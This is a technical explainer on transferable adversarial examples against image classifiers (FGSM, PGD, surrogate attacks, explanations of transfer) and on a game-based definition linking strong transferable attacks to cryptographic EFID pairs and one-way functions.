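# Transferable adversarial attacks and whether they imply cryptographic hardness

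## Adversarial examples and the cryptographic terms needed

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model err, even though the correct answer is clear to a person. According to *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019), such attacks were first discovered against spam filters and malware detectors, and later against image classifiers, voice recognition and many other systems. An adversarial example computed on one neural network often fools another, even one with a different design trained on different data. Researchers call this property transfer, and it is hard to explain.

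Most work on transfer is experimental, but Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) connected it with cryptography in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. They defined a much stricter kind of attack, which must fool every defender with comparable resources and escape detection. They proved that any such attack yields a pair of probability distributions of the kind that cryptography relies on. Understanding this result requires a few terms from each field.

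### An image that fools a network

The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed every pixel in a photograph of a panda very slightly, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon" (caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). The two pictures look the same to a person.

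The attack works as follows. A network learns by reducing a cost J, a number that grows as its answer moves away from the correct label y. The same calculation that guides training also gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the cost. The attacker moves every pixel one small step ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one and θ the network's parameters. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The attack needs only one gradient calculation per image. It was also tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a larger ε of 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to people. The error rate of a simple classifier rose to 99.9%, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of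 97.6%.

The formula contains θ, so the attacker must have the network's parameters, which is called white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Transfer can get around this limit. The attacker trains or downloads another model (the surrogate), uses full access to it to compute adversarial examples, and sends them to the model whose parameters are unavailable (the target).

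The transfer rate is the fraction of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. Suppose two models both label 1,000 images correctly, and an attacker alters all 1,000 using the first model as surrogate. If 800 of the altered images fool the surrogate, and 200 of those also fool the target, the transfer rate is 200/800, or 25%. If another 30 images fool only the target, the target's error rate over all the altered images is 230/1,000, or 23%. The two rates can differ much more than this. If only 100 of the altered images fool the surrogate, and 50 of those but no others fool the target, the transfer rate is 50% and the target's error rate is 5%.

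Published figures do not all have the same denominator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one whose training included adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training. The defended network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made on the ordinary network, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made on the defended one. Both percentages are out of all the examples, so neither is a transfer rate in the sense above. They do show that swapping surrogate and target can double the error rate.

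In the same experiment, the defended network erred on 17.9% of the examples made with its own parameters, slightly less often than on examples made with the other network's. White-box access therefore does not always make a one-step attack stronger. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes later work with the same pattern and attributes it to gradient masking, in which training leaves a network's gradients a poor guide to its weak spots without removing them.

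### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

Much of cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Given f(x) for a random x, no feasible algorithm has more than a small probability of finding an input, either x or another, that f maps to the same value. *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) lists several candidates. The most familiar is multiplication. A computer can quickly multiply two large random primes, but there is no publicly known efficient method for recovering them from the product on an ordinary computer.

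The usual measure of feasibility in this subject is circuit size, the number of logic gates in a circuit that carries out the computation. The lecture notes for the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a course on computational complexity, call a function (S, ε)-one-way if every circuit of size at most S inverts it with probability at most ε.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. They don't exist if P = NP, which roughly means that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Håstad and colleagues note that P ≠ NP is not known to be enough to guarantee that they exist. P ≠ NP would only mean that some inputs are hard, whereas a one-way function must be hard to invert on typical inputs. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, and Degwekar and colleagues describe this as a minimal assumption in cryptography.

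A pseudorandom generator is an efficient, deterministic algorithm that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no feasible test can distinguish from a truly random one. For example, a generator G might turn n bits into 2n bits.

With n = 10 there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 seeds, so G can produce at most 1,024 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible 20-bit strings, or one in 1,024. With n = 128, a realistic length, it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) of the 2²⁵⁶ (about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷) possible strings. A cryptography textbook from Oregon State University recommends keeping in mind both the share of strings that G can produce and their absolute number. The outputs are a tiny share of all strings, which makes them very unlike true randomness, but there are far too many to list, so the difference can stay hidden.

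### Two ways of telling distributions apart

A test, or distinguisher, receives a string and returns 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between the probability that it returns 1 on an output of G and the probability that it returns 1 on a truly random string. An advantage of 0 means the test does no better than guessing, and an advantage of 1 means it is always right.

The statistical distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest advantage that any test can reach, however much computation it needs. It has a simple formula, half the sum of the differences in probability over all strings:

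½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

For the generator with n = 10, suppose that no two seeds give the same output. Each of the 1,024 reachable strings has probability 1/1,024 under G and 1/1,048,576 under true randomness. Each of the other 1,047,552 strings has probability 0 under G and 1/1,048,576 under true randomness. The differences add up to 2 × (1 − 1/1,024), and the statistical distance is half of that, about 0.999. In general the distance is at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and it is larger if some seeds give the same output.

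The brute-force test behind this number runs G on every seed and answers 1 if any output matches the string it received. It always accepts an output of G, and it accepts a random string with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. The test needs up to 2ⁿ runs of G. For n = 10, that is at most 1,024 runs, which a laptop can finish almost instantly. For n = 128, a machine doing a billion billion runs a second would need about ten trillion years.

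Computational indistinguishability takes into account how much computation a test needs. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable, for a size S and a bound ε, if no circuit of size at most S has an advantage greater than ε. This is weaker than statistical closeness, which rules out every good test, fast or slow. If the statistical distance is large, a good test exists but may take too much computation to run, and G is secure when every good test for its output does.

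Papers define advantage in ways that can differ by a factor of two. Głuch and colleagues use a guessing game in which a sender flips a fair coin to choose between two distributions and draws a sample from the chosen one. The distinguisher then guesses which distribution the sample came from. They write its chance of winning as ½ + γ and call γ the advantage. Their γ is half the advantage defined above, so a test with an advantage of 0.2 under the earlier definition has γ = 0.1 and wins 60% of the rounds.

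### EFID pairs and Goldreich's equivalence

An EFID pair consists of two distributions that are **e**fficiently samplable, statistically **f**ar apart and computationally **i**n**d**istinguishable. For example, if G is a pseudorandom generator that turns n-bit seeds into 2n-bit strings, its outputs and truly random 2n-bit strings form such a pair. Both are easy to sample, the first by running G on a random seed and the second by flipping 2n coins. Their statistical distance is at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, but no feasible test can tell them apart, by the definition of a pseudorandom generator.

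Without the requirement of efficient sampling, we can prove that such pairs exist without any unproven assumption. We can choose 2ⁿ strings of length 2n at random and call them the special set. Any one small circuit will almost certainly accept about the same share of the special strings as of all strings, because the special set is a large random sample. There are so few small circuits, compared with the number of possible sets, that for some set this holds for every small circuit at once. But this argument gives no quick way to draw from the set, and a list of 2ⁿ strings is too long to store, so a cryptographer, who has to produce the samples, can't use it.

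Goldreich (1990), in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, settled what efficient sampling adds. He proved that EFID pairs exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do. His definitions are asymptotic: the sampler runs in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of n, and every polynomial-time test must fail. For "far apart" he asks only that the distance stay above 1/nᶜ for some constant c, a much lower bar than the one G clears. (His sum leaves out the factor ½, which makes no difference at this level of precision.)

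One direction is the example just given. The other starts from any EFID pair, X and Y, and builds a generator in three steps.

1. Replace each distribution by a long list of independent samples from it. Small differences accumulate, so an unlimited test can now tell the two kinds of list apart almost without error. A fast test still cannot. If it could, then changing the samples from X to Y one at a time would alter its answer noticeably at some point in the list, and that would give a fast test for single samples.
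2. Attach a one-bit label to a list in two different ways. In the first version, F, the label is 0 for a list from X and 1 for a list from Y. In the second version, D, the label is a fresh coin flip that has nothing to do with the list. No fast test separates F from D, since it would have to recognise where a list came from. Yet D contains almost one bit more randomness than F, because in F the list all but determines its label.
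3. F now looks to every fast test as if it held more randomness than it does, a property with the name of false entropy. Combine many copies of F and apply hash functions, which compress and even out the randomness. The result is a string that looks uniformly random and is longer than the seed that produced it. This step is due to Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby, who published it in 1989.

A generator such as G is also a one-way function. If someone could quickly recover seeds from its outputs, they could test any string by running the recovery method on it, applying G to the result and checking whether the string comes back. The check would often succeed on outputs of G and almost never on random strings, so it would be a fast test of the kind the definition rules out. Building a generator from a one-way function is much harder. Håstad and colleagues showed how to do it from any one-way function,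 in a paper that merges results announced in 1989 and 1990.

EFID pairs exist exactly when pseudorandom generators exist, and pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions exist. The survey *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* directly states the equivalence of one-way functions and EFID pairs as a single theorem. This equivalence is not obvious, because inverting a function is a search problem and telling two distributions apart is a decision problem, a contrast drawn in *Quantum One-Way Functions and Related Cryptographic Primitives* (2026). Proving that a specific pair is an EFID pair in Goldreich's sense would also prove that P ≠ NP.

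This gives "computationally hard" a definite meaning that can be applied to attacks on classifiers. The panda picture does not meet this definition, because a change too small for the eye to see may be easy for a short program to detect, and a network that misreads the picture may simply have learned badly. The question for transferable attacks is whether images that fool every classifier anyone has tried would prove that the task is computationally hard, or only that the classifiers are similar. The task may require more computation than any of those classifiers had, as the brute-force test does for G. Or the classifiers may have learned similar things from similar data and so make the same mistakes, in which case a different model of the same size would classify the images correctly.

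## Why an attack on one model works on another

An attack computed on a surrogate model does not use the target's parameters, yet it often succeeds against the target. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2014, most of them backed by experiments.

### The steps of a transfer attack

The attacker first obtains a surrogate model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who cannot query the target and instead trains a surrogate on data similar to the target's training data. An attacker who can query the target can do better by recording its answers and training the surrogate to reproduce them. According to the overview *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the transfer rate rises as the surrogate more accurately learns the target's decision boundary, which is the surface in input space where the target's answer changes.

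The attacker then computes a perturbation, which is the change to add to the input. The one-step attack on the panda picture is the simplest method. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is stronger and takes many small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ̂, xₜ, y)) )

Here θ̂ are the surrogate's parameters and α is the step size. After each step, Π moves the image back within the permitted distance of the original. Suppose no pixel may change by more than 8 of the 256 grey levels, and each step is 2 levels. A pixel that starts at 100 and always moves upwards reaches 108 after four steps, and Π keeps it there. Other attacks instead limit the perturbation's length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

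Finally, the attacker submits the altered images to the target. If the attacker stops altering an image as soon as the surrogate misclassifies it, the image may fall just short of the target's decision boundary. Attackers who want their attacks to transfer therefore tend to use the whole permitted distance, as Demontis and colleagues do.

### The first observation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to report that adversarial examples transfer between neural networks. In one experiment they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half and had different layer sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the second half. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that would make A err, then gave the altered image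 to B and C. They repeated the test with the changes enlarged. The table gives the share of all test images each network misclassified. Sizes are the typical change per pixel, where black is 0 and white is 1.

| Test images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Change that fools A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
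| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes hardly transferred to network C. The enlarged changes fooled it on 43% of the images, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. A and C were therefore vulnerable to changes in the same direction, but differed in how large a change it took to fool them. Training data also mattered, since B had learned from the same images as A and was much easier to fool than C.

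Szegedy and colleagues did not explain transfer. They calculated how strongly each layer of a network can magnify a small change, but noted that this did not account for the same examples fooling other networks. They suggested that adversarial examples might lie in very improbable "pockets" that are nevertheless close to almost every image.

### Shared directions

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation of transfer, arguing that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is the same for every image, and tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 (ignoring signs) and a change of 0.1 in each pixel, the score can move by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84. Two linear classifiers with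 similar weights are vulnerable to the same changes. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* illustrates this with two logistic regressions, a kind of linear classifier, which learned similar weights from different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s.

If networks are close to linear, the adversarial examples around an image should fill a wide region, giving an attacker many directions to choose from. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many by looking for mutually perpendicular perturbations that each fool the model. Their search used a geometric result. If fooling the model takes a fraction α of the largest increase in loss that a perturbation of the permitted length can produce, at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can work. This is because the squared components of the gradient, scaled to length 1, cannot add up to more than 1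 along perpendicular directions. If α is one fifth, up to 25 directions can work.

In one experiment with two simple networks trained on MNIST, an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random perturbations from the space that the directions span fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. An attacker therefore doesn't need to find one exact direction. The overlap was much smaller between two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. An average of 15.18 directions fooled the surrogate, and 2.24 of these also fooled the target.

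They also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. Along the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the original image, and the gap between the surrogate's and target's boundaries was 0.32. Adversarial training of the target widened this gap to 0.63. The attack moved the image by 5 units, more than enough to cross both boundaries. Adversarial training made the target harder to attack directly but barely moved its boundary.

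### A conjecture and its counterexample

These results suggest a general rule, which Tramèr and colleagues stated as a hypothesis. If two models are both accurate on a task and both vulnerable to adversarial examples, then those made on one should transfer to the other. If this were true, an accurate model could resist transferred attacks only if it also resisted attacks made with its own parameters.

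They proved a limited version of the rule for perturbations that depend only on the data. To make a 3 look more like a 7, for example, an attacker can add a small multiple of the difference between the average 7 and the average 3. This requires no surrogate model. In their experiment, the attack reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98.2% to 39%, and that of a simple neural network from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 76%.

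However, Tramèr and colleagues themselves constructed a counterexample to the general rule. They trained a linear classifier and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, to distinguish 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that their values had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s.

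The product of the two pixels now gave the correct answer every time. The quadratic classifier learned to use it, but the linear classifier could not, because no weighted sum of the two pixels separates the cases. After training on the altered images, both classifiers were still vulnerable, but to different perturbations. Changing signs in the centre pixels fooled only the quadratic classifier, and ordinary gradient attacks on the linear classifier fooled only that classifier.

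Differences between two models can stop an attack made on one from working on the other, but an attacker could still fool both by combining a perturbation made for each.

### Gradient alignment

Demontis and colleagues worked out how much of an attack's strength survives the move to another model. Let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's cost and g the gradient of the target's cost, both at the original image. For a perturbation of length ε along ĝ, the target's cost rises by approximately

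ε · (ĝ · g) / |ĝ|

An attacker with the target's parameters would move along g and raise the loss by ε · |g|. The ratio of the transferred attack's increase to this direct attack's increase is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. For example, if an image has two pixels, with ĝ = (3, 4) and g = (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, so the transferred attack is 96% as strong as a direct one. If g were (4, −3), the cosine would be 0 and the transferred attack would have no effect, to a first approximation.

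Two unrelated directions in a 784-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. Much closer alignment between two models' gradients is a sign that the models have learned something in common.

The formula also depends on the target, since a model with large gradients is easier to fool with attacks built on any surrogate. A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss function would change if it were trained on a different sample of the same data. If it would change a lot, an attack on the surrogate may exploit a peculiarity that no other model has.

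To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for the targets and a separate 5,900 for the surrogates. They compared six types of classifier, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The simpler version usually had stronger regularisation, a training penalty that favours smoother functions. Attacks from simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even when those surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. Gradient alignment also correlated with the ratio of the target's error under a transferred attack to its error under a direct one.

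Alignment predicts transfer well, but it does not explain why independently trained models have similar gradients. It also does not explain transfer to random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradients. Small perturbations made on other models still fooled them. One tree checked whether a pixel's value was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which was enough to change the answer.

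This weakness came from how the trees choose their thresholds, and a threshold halfway between black and white would have withstood the change. Random forests were much more robust in a second experiment with Android malware, where the attacker could change at most 30 of 5,000 features and was unlikely to affect every tree.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that attacks transfer because different networks trained on the same kind of data are likely to learn the same faint patterns. These patterns help to predict an image's correct label but mean nothing to people. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use them as readily as a tail or a pair of ears. An attacker can make them indicate the wrong label with a change too small for a person to notice.

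The definitions are for tasks with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted so that its average is 0. It is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning that f tends to agree with the label y. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive even after an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to every image. A useful feature that fails this second test is called non-robust.

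The main experiment tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and followed these steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. They perturbed each training image slightly until this network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled the image with that class. An image of a dog might now have the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
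3. They trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images.
4. They tested the new network on the original, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. When the new labels were random, the second network still classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content of the images would have learned those wrong labels and misclassified almost every test image. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images.

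Ilyas and colleagues then connected this result to transfer by training five network designs on the relabelled data, whose perturbations came from a network called ResNet-50. When the same designs were trained normally, attacks on ResNet-50 most often fooled the ones that had learned most from the relabelled data. This is the expected result if transfer depends on learning the same patterns, although five designs are a small sample.

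Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that part of the accuracy may come from faint traces of robust features, such as recognisable shapes, that the perturbations also contain. He estimated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. The objection applies less to the version with fixed wrong labels, because the robust features in its original images would lead a model to the wrong answer.

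### Attacks that do not transfer

If adversarial examples always came from patterns in the data, they should all transfer to some extent. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed how to make ones that do not. He trained a network f on CIFAR-10, along with ten others of the same design, ResNet18, that started from different random weights. For each image, he looked for a perturbation that would make f choose a particular wrong class while the other ten continued to give the correct answer. In symbols, the attack minimises

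J(f, x, wrong class) + average over the ten of J(fᵢ, x, correct class)

He then tested the attacks on newly trained networks not used to create them. Ordinary PGD attacks made f choose the wrong class 99.6% of the time, and made a new network choose the same wrong class 52.1% of the time. His modified attacks succeeded on f 98.6% of the time but transferred to a new network only 0.8% of the time. For attacks with a limit on length, the modification reduced transfer from 82.5% to 1.7%.

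Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on relabelled PGD examples classified 23.7% of the original test images correctly. With his own examples, accuracy was 2.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbations in his examples contained nothing for the network to learn from, so it learned to match the visible content to the consistently wrong labels.

Nakkiran also built a task with no hidden patterns, in which a classifier must tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can solve the task even when every pixel is changed by 0.9. Nakkiran gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and trained a ResNet18 until it had memorised almost all of them. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to reverse the network's answer on nearly every test image. The vulnerability came from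 memorising the wrong labels, and stopping the training early avoided it.

Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network, and these do not transfer. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they agreed such examples exist and had never claimed otherwise. They saw the result as further evidence for their explanation of transfer, since removing the predictive patterns from the perturbations also removed the transfer. That reading fits both sets of experiments. The existence of non-transferable examples gives defenders little reassurance, though, because standard attack methods find transferable ones without special effort.

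### Features in superposition

More recent work looks for the similarity between models in their internal features. A feature is a direction in a network's activation space that represents some property of the input. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions cannot then all be perpendicular, so increasing one feature also changes the measured values of others, an effect called interference. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks exploit this interference, and that they transfer when two networks' features are arranged in the same way.

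In an invented example, a network receives separate amounts of evidence for four classes (cat, dog, ship and truck) and should choose the class with the most. It can store only two numbers, so it uses cat evidence minus ship evidence as its score for cat, and dog evidence minus truck evidence as its score for dog. For an image with 1.0 of cat evidence, 0.8 of dog evidence and nothing else, the scores are 1.0 and 0.8, and the network correctly answers "cat".

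An attacker adds 0.3 of evidence for ship. The score for cat falls to 0.7 and the network outputs "dog", although the evidence for cat is still the strongest. A second network might store cat minus truck and dog minus ship. The same attack would leave its score for cat at 1.0 and lower its score for dog to 0.5, so its output would still be correct and cat's lead over dog would grow.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea on an artificial task of the same type, using small networks that had to compress their input. They varied the correlations between the evidence for different classes in the training data. With no correlation, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, separately trained networks arranged their features almost identically,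 and 98% transferred. In networks with enough dimensions for every class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

These transfer rates apply only to the artificial task. In image classifiers, the researchers found that networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes in similar ways, as the explanation requires. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, but they do not conclude that it is necessary.

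Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, they found that more superposition made a network more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18 they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and had to estimate superposition indirectly. Because their experiments concern vulnerability in general, the results only indirectly support superposition as an explanation of transfer.

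The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes that large networks converge on similar internal representations. If so, similar arrangements of features would be common well beyond these small examples.

### Similarity and computational hardness

All these explanations attribute transfer to something the surrogate and target share, whether a boundary, a gradient, a predictive pattern or an arrangement of features. None of them implies that classifying the altered images correctly takes more computation than the target has.

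Attacks failed on several models in the experiments that were no larger than the model the attack was made on. Attacks on Tramèr and colleagues' quadratic classifier did not affect their linear one, which is simpler. Nakkiran's new networks had the same design as the network his modified attacks were made on, yet those attacks almost never made them choose the intended wrong class. Stevinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which making the features of different models less correlated reduced transfer.

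Training a model that differs in ways that block transfer may be difficult in practice. Much of the similarity between models comes from their data, and a defender usually has to train on the same kind of data as everyone else. In Nakkiran's experiment, half of the ordinary PGD attacks still transferred to networks with new random starting weights.

A high transfer rate across many classifiers is weak evidence of computational hardness, because hardness is a claim about every circuit up to a given size, including those that no existing training method would produce.

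## A stricter definition: attacks that fool every defender undetected

Głuch and colleagues define a transferable attack as one that fools every defender up to a given circuit size, with none of them able to recognise it as an attack. Claims of computational hardness likewise cover every circuit up to a given size. The name "strong transferable attack" distinguishes this definition from ordinary transfer.

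### The game

An attacker and a defender, whom the paper calls Alice and Bob, play the game on a learning task. A learning task is a random draw of a distribution D of ordinary inputs and a function h that gives every possible input its correct label, 0 or 1. For example, D might produce photographs of cats and dogs, with label 0 for cats and 1 for dogs. The players know how D and h are drawn, but they learn about the drawn D and h only from labelled samples, which are inputs from D with their correct labels.

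The game then runs as follows:

1. The random draw fixes D and h.
2. The attacker reads labelled samples and computes a batch of q inputs, x = (x₁, …, x_q). It may choose any inputs, including ones that D would never produce.
3. The defender receives the batch without labels. It may read labelled samples of its own, and it returns one answer per input, y = (y₁, …, y_q).

Both players are circuits. The attacker has at most S_A gates and the defender at most S_B. Each bit of a sample takes up an input gate, so these limits also cap the number of samples a player can read.

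*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) explains why D and h must be drawn at random. (This is a follow-up by the same Głuch, whose name is spelled differently here.) The designer of a circuit can build any fixed information into it, so if D and h were the same every time, some circuit would contain the right answers and there would be nothing to learn.

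### The conditions and their parameters

The definition has six parameters. The values on the right are for illustration.

| Parameter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Error rate that a trained classifier can reach on ordinary data | 1% |
| q | Number of inputs in the batch | 1,600 |
| S_A | Maximum size of the attacker, in gates | 1 billion |
| S_B | Maximum size of any defender, in gates | 10 billion |
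| c | Minimum probability that a defender makes too many errors | 0.9 |
| s | Twice the largest advantage that any test may have | 0.02 |

The first condition is that the task is learnable, meaning that some circuit within the size limit produces, with high probability, a classifier that mislabels at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. Without this condition, an attack would be trivial on some tasks. If h labeled every input by coin flip, the attacker could send ordinary data, and every defender would get about half of it wrong. The formal definition in the paper's appendix omits this condition, but the theorems that use the definition assume it separately.

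The second condition is transferability. Let err(x, y) be the share of the q answers that differ from the correct labels. For every defender of size at most S_B,

Pr[ err(x, y) > 2ε ] ≥ c

The probability is over the draw of the task, the samples and the players' random choices. With the example values, every defender must give more than 32 wrong answers out of 1,600 in at least 90% of games.

The third condition is undetectability. Let x′ be a batch of q ordinary inputs from D. For every circuit B of size at most S_B that outputs a single bit,

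| Pr[B(x′) = 0] − Pr[B(x) = 0] | ≤ s/2

The left-hand side is B's advantage as a test. With s = 0.02, a test that raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary batches can raise one on at most 6% of the attacker's batches.

The threshold of 2ε distinguishes the attack from chance errors. A classifier with an error rate of 1% makes 16 mistakes on average in an ordinary batch of 1,600. By a standard bound, which Głuch and colleagues use in a later proof, the probability of more than 2εq mistakes is at most e^(−εq/3), which here is e^(−16/3), or about 0.5%. Anyone who had the correct labels could therefore spot the attack by counting a trained classifier's errors, but the defender doesn't have them.

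The batch must also be reasonably large. If q = 1, a defender that answers by coin flip is wrong half the time, so c can't be more than 0.5. With q = 1,600, the same defender makes about 800 errors and loses almost every game. The attack Głuch and colleagues construct uses q = 16/ε and c = 9/10, which gives the 1,600 inputs in the example.

A larger batch also gives a test more evidence. In the follow-up paper, Gluch and colleagues replace the threshold with averages. The defender answers each input and may also flag it as suspicious. The attack succeeds if the expected share of wrong answers is high and the defender flags the attacker's inputs about as often as ordinary ones. Under that definition, an attacker who succeeds with a large batch can also succeed with any smaller one by sending a random subset, but success with a small batch does not imply success with a larger one.

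The original paper gives two versions of the transferability condition. The informal version in the main text requires only defenders of size up to S_A to err, while the formal version extends this to defenders of size up to S_B, so it is stricter whenever S_B is larger than S_A. With the sizes in the table, an attack could satisfy the informal version even if a defender with 5 billion gates answered every input correctly, provided that defender could not detect the attack, but it would not satisfy the formal version.

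The values of c and s matter as much as the wording. The formal definition requires s to be smaller than c, but the attack in the paper's main theorem has c = 3/24 and s = 19/24. Such an attack has to push a defender past 2ε errors only one time in eight, and a test may have an advantage of almost 0.4. This is much weaker than an attack with c = 0.9 and s close to 0.

### Differences from ordinary transfer

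Ordinary attacks keep each altered image within a fixed distance of a real one. In this game the attacker may send any images, even entirely new photographs, as long as the defender cannot tell the batch as a whole from an ordinary one. Defences that guarantee correct answers within a certain distance of ordinary images therefore offer no guarantee here.

The definition also includes no surrogate model and no particular target. Głuch and colleagues acknowledge that this use of "transferable" is slightly unusual. They suggest imagining that the attacker trains its own model, finds adversarial examples for it and sends those, but the definition's conditions concern only the batch that is sent. The follow-up paper contrasts this with universal perturbations, in which the same change fools one model on most images. A strong transferable attack instead uses a single source of inputs to fool every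 model in a class.

In an ordinary transfer experiment, the target model has finished training before the attack arrives. Under the stricter definition, the defender can see the batch first and then train a classifier specifically for those 1,600 inputs. Learning theorists call this transductive learning, and several proposed defences rely on it.

The definition fixes one attacker and then considers every defender, including those designed to beat it. The defender may therefore know the attacker's method, but not its random choices. This rules out some simple tricks. For example, if the attacker sent only inputs that look like one class but belong to the other, a defender could reverse all its answers and get everything right.

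If a task has no strong transferable attack, then for each attacker there is a defender that answers correctly or a test that detects the attack. The defender or test may differ from one attacker to the next, so there may be no single defence that works against all of them.

The error rate that an attack must cause under this definition is lower than most experiments achieve. A defender that gets 1,567 of the 1,600 inputs right, almost 98%, still has too many errors. With an ε of 2% the threshold would be 4%, and even the weakest transfer in the MNIST experiment by Szegedy and colleagues exceeded that. The hard part is causing enough errors in every defender at once without any of them being able to detect the attack.

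The follow-up paper points out that causing errors and avoiding detection are each easy alone. An attacker can cause errors by sending inputs unlike any ordinary data, if their correct labels are hard to work out, and can avoid detection by sending a batch of ordinary data. Głuch and colleagues describe an intuition for why an attacker might not manage both, which is that the more challenging an input is, the easier it should be to detect.

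### Noise images

Suppose the task is to label photographs, and the attacker sends 1,600 images in which every pixel has a random grey level from 0 to 255. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but in these noise images they differ by about 85 levels on average. A small circuit can average this difference over a few hundred pairs of pixels and compare the result with a threshold. Its advantage in distinguishing the noise images from photographs would be close to 1, far above the 0.01 allowed in the example, so the attack fails the undetectability requirement.

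Whether a noise attack satisfies transferability depends on how h labels noise, since h gives every possible image a label, even one that shows nothing. If h labels all noise "dog", a defender that learns this rule or has it built in will make no mistakes. If h labels noise images without any pattern, every defender gets about half of them wrong, so the attack satisfies transferability even though those labels have no meaning for the real task. The undetectability requirement rules out such attacks.

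### Perturbations made on one surrogate

The attacker could instead run PGD on a surrogate to alter 1,600 ordinary photographs slightly. This standard transfer attack has trouble with both conditions.

An attack is not transferable if even one defender stays accurate against it. Nakkiran's task of telling nearly black images from nearly white ones has such a defender, a simple linear classifier that withstands even very large changes to the images.

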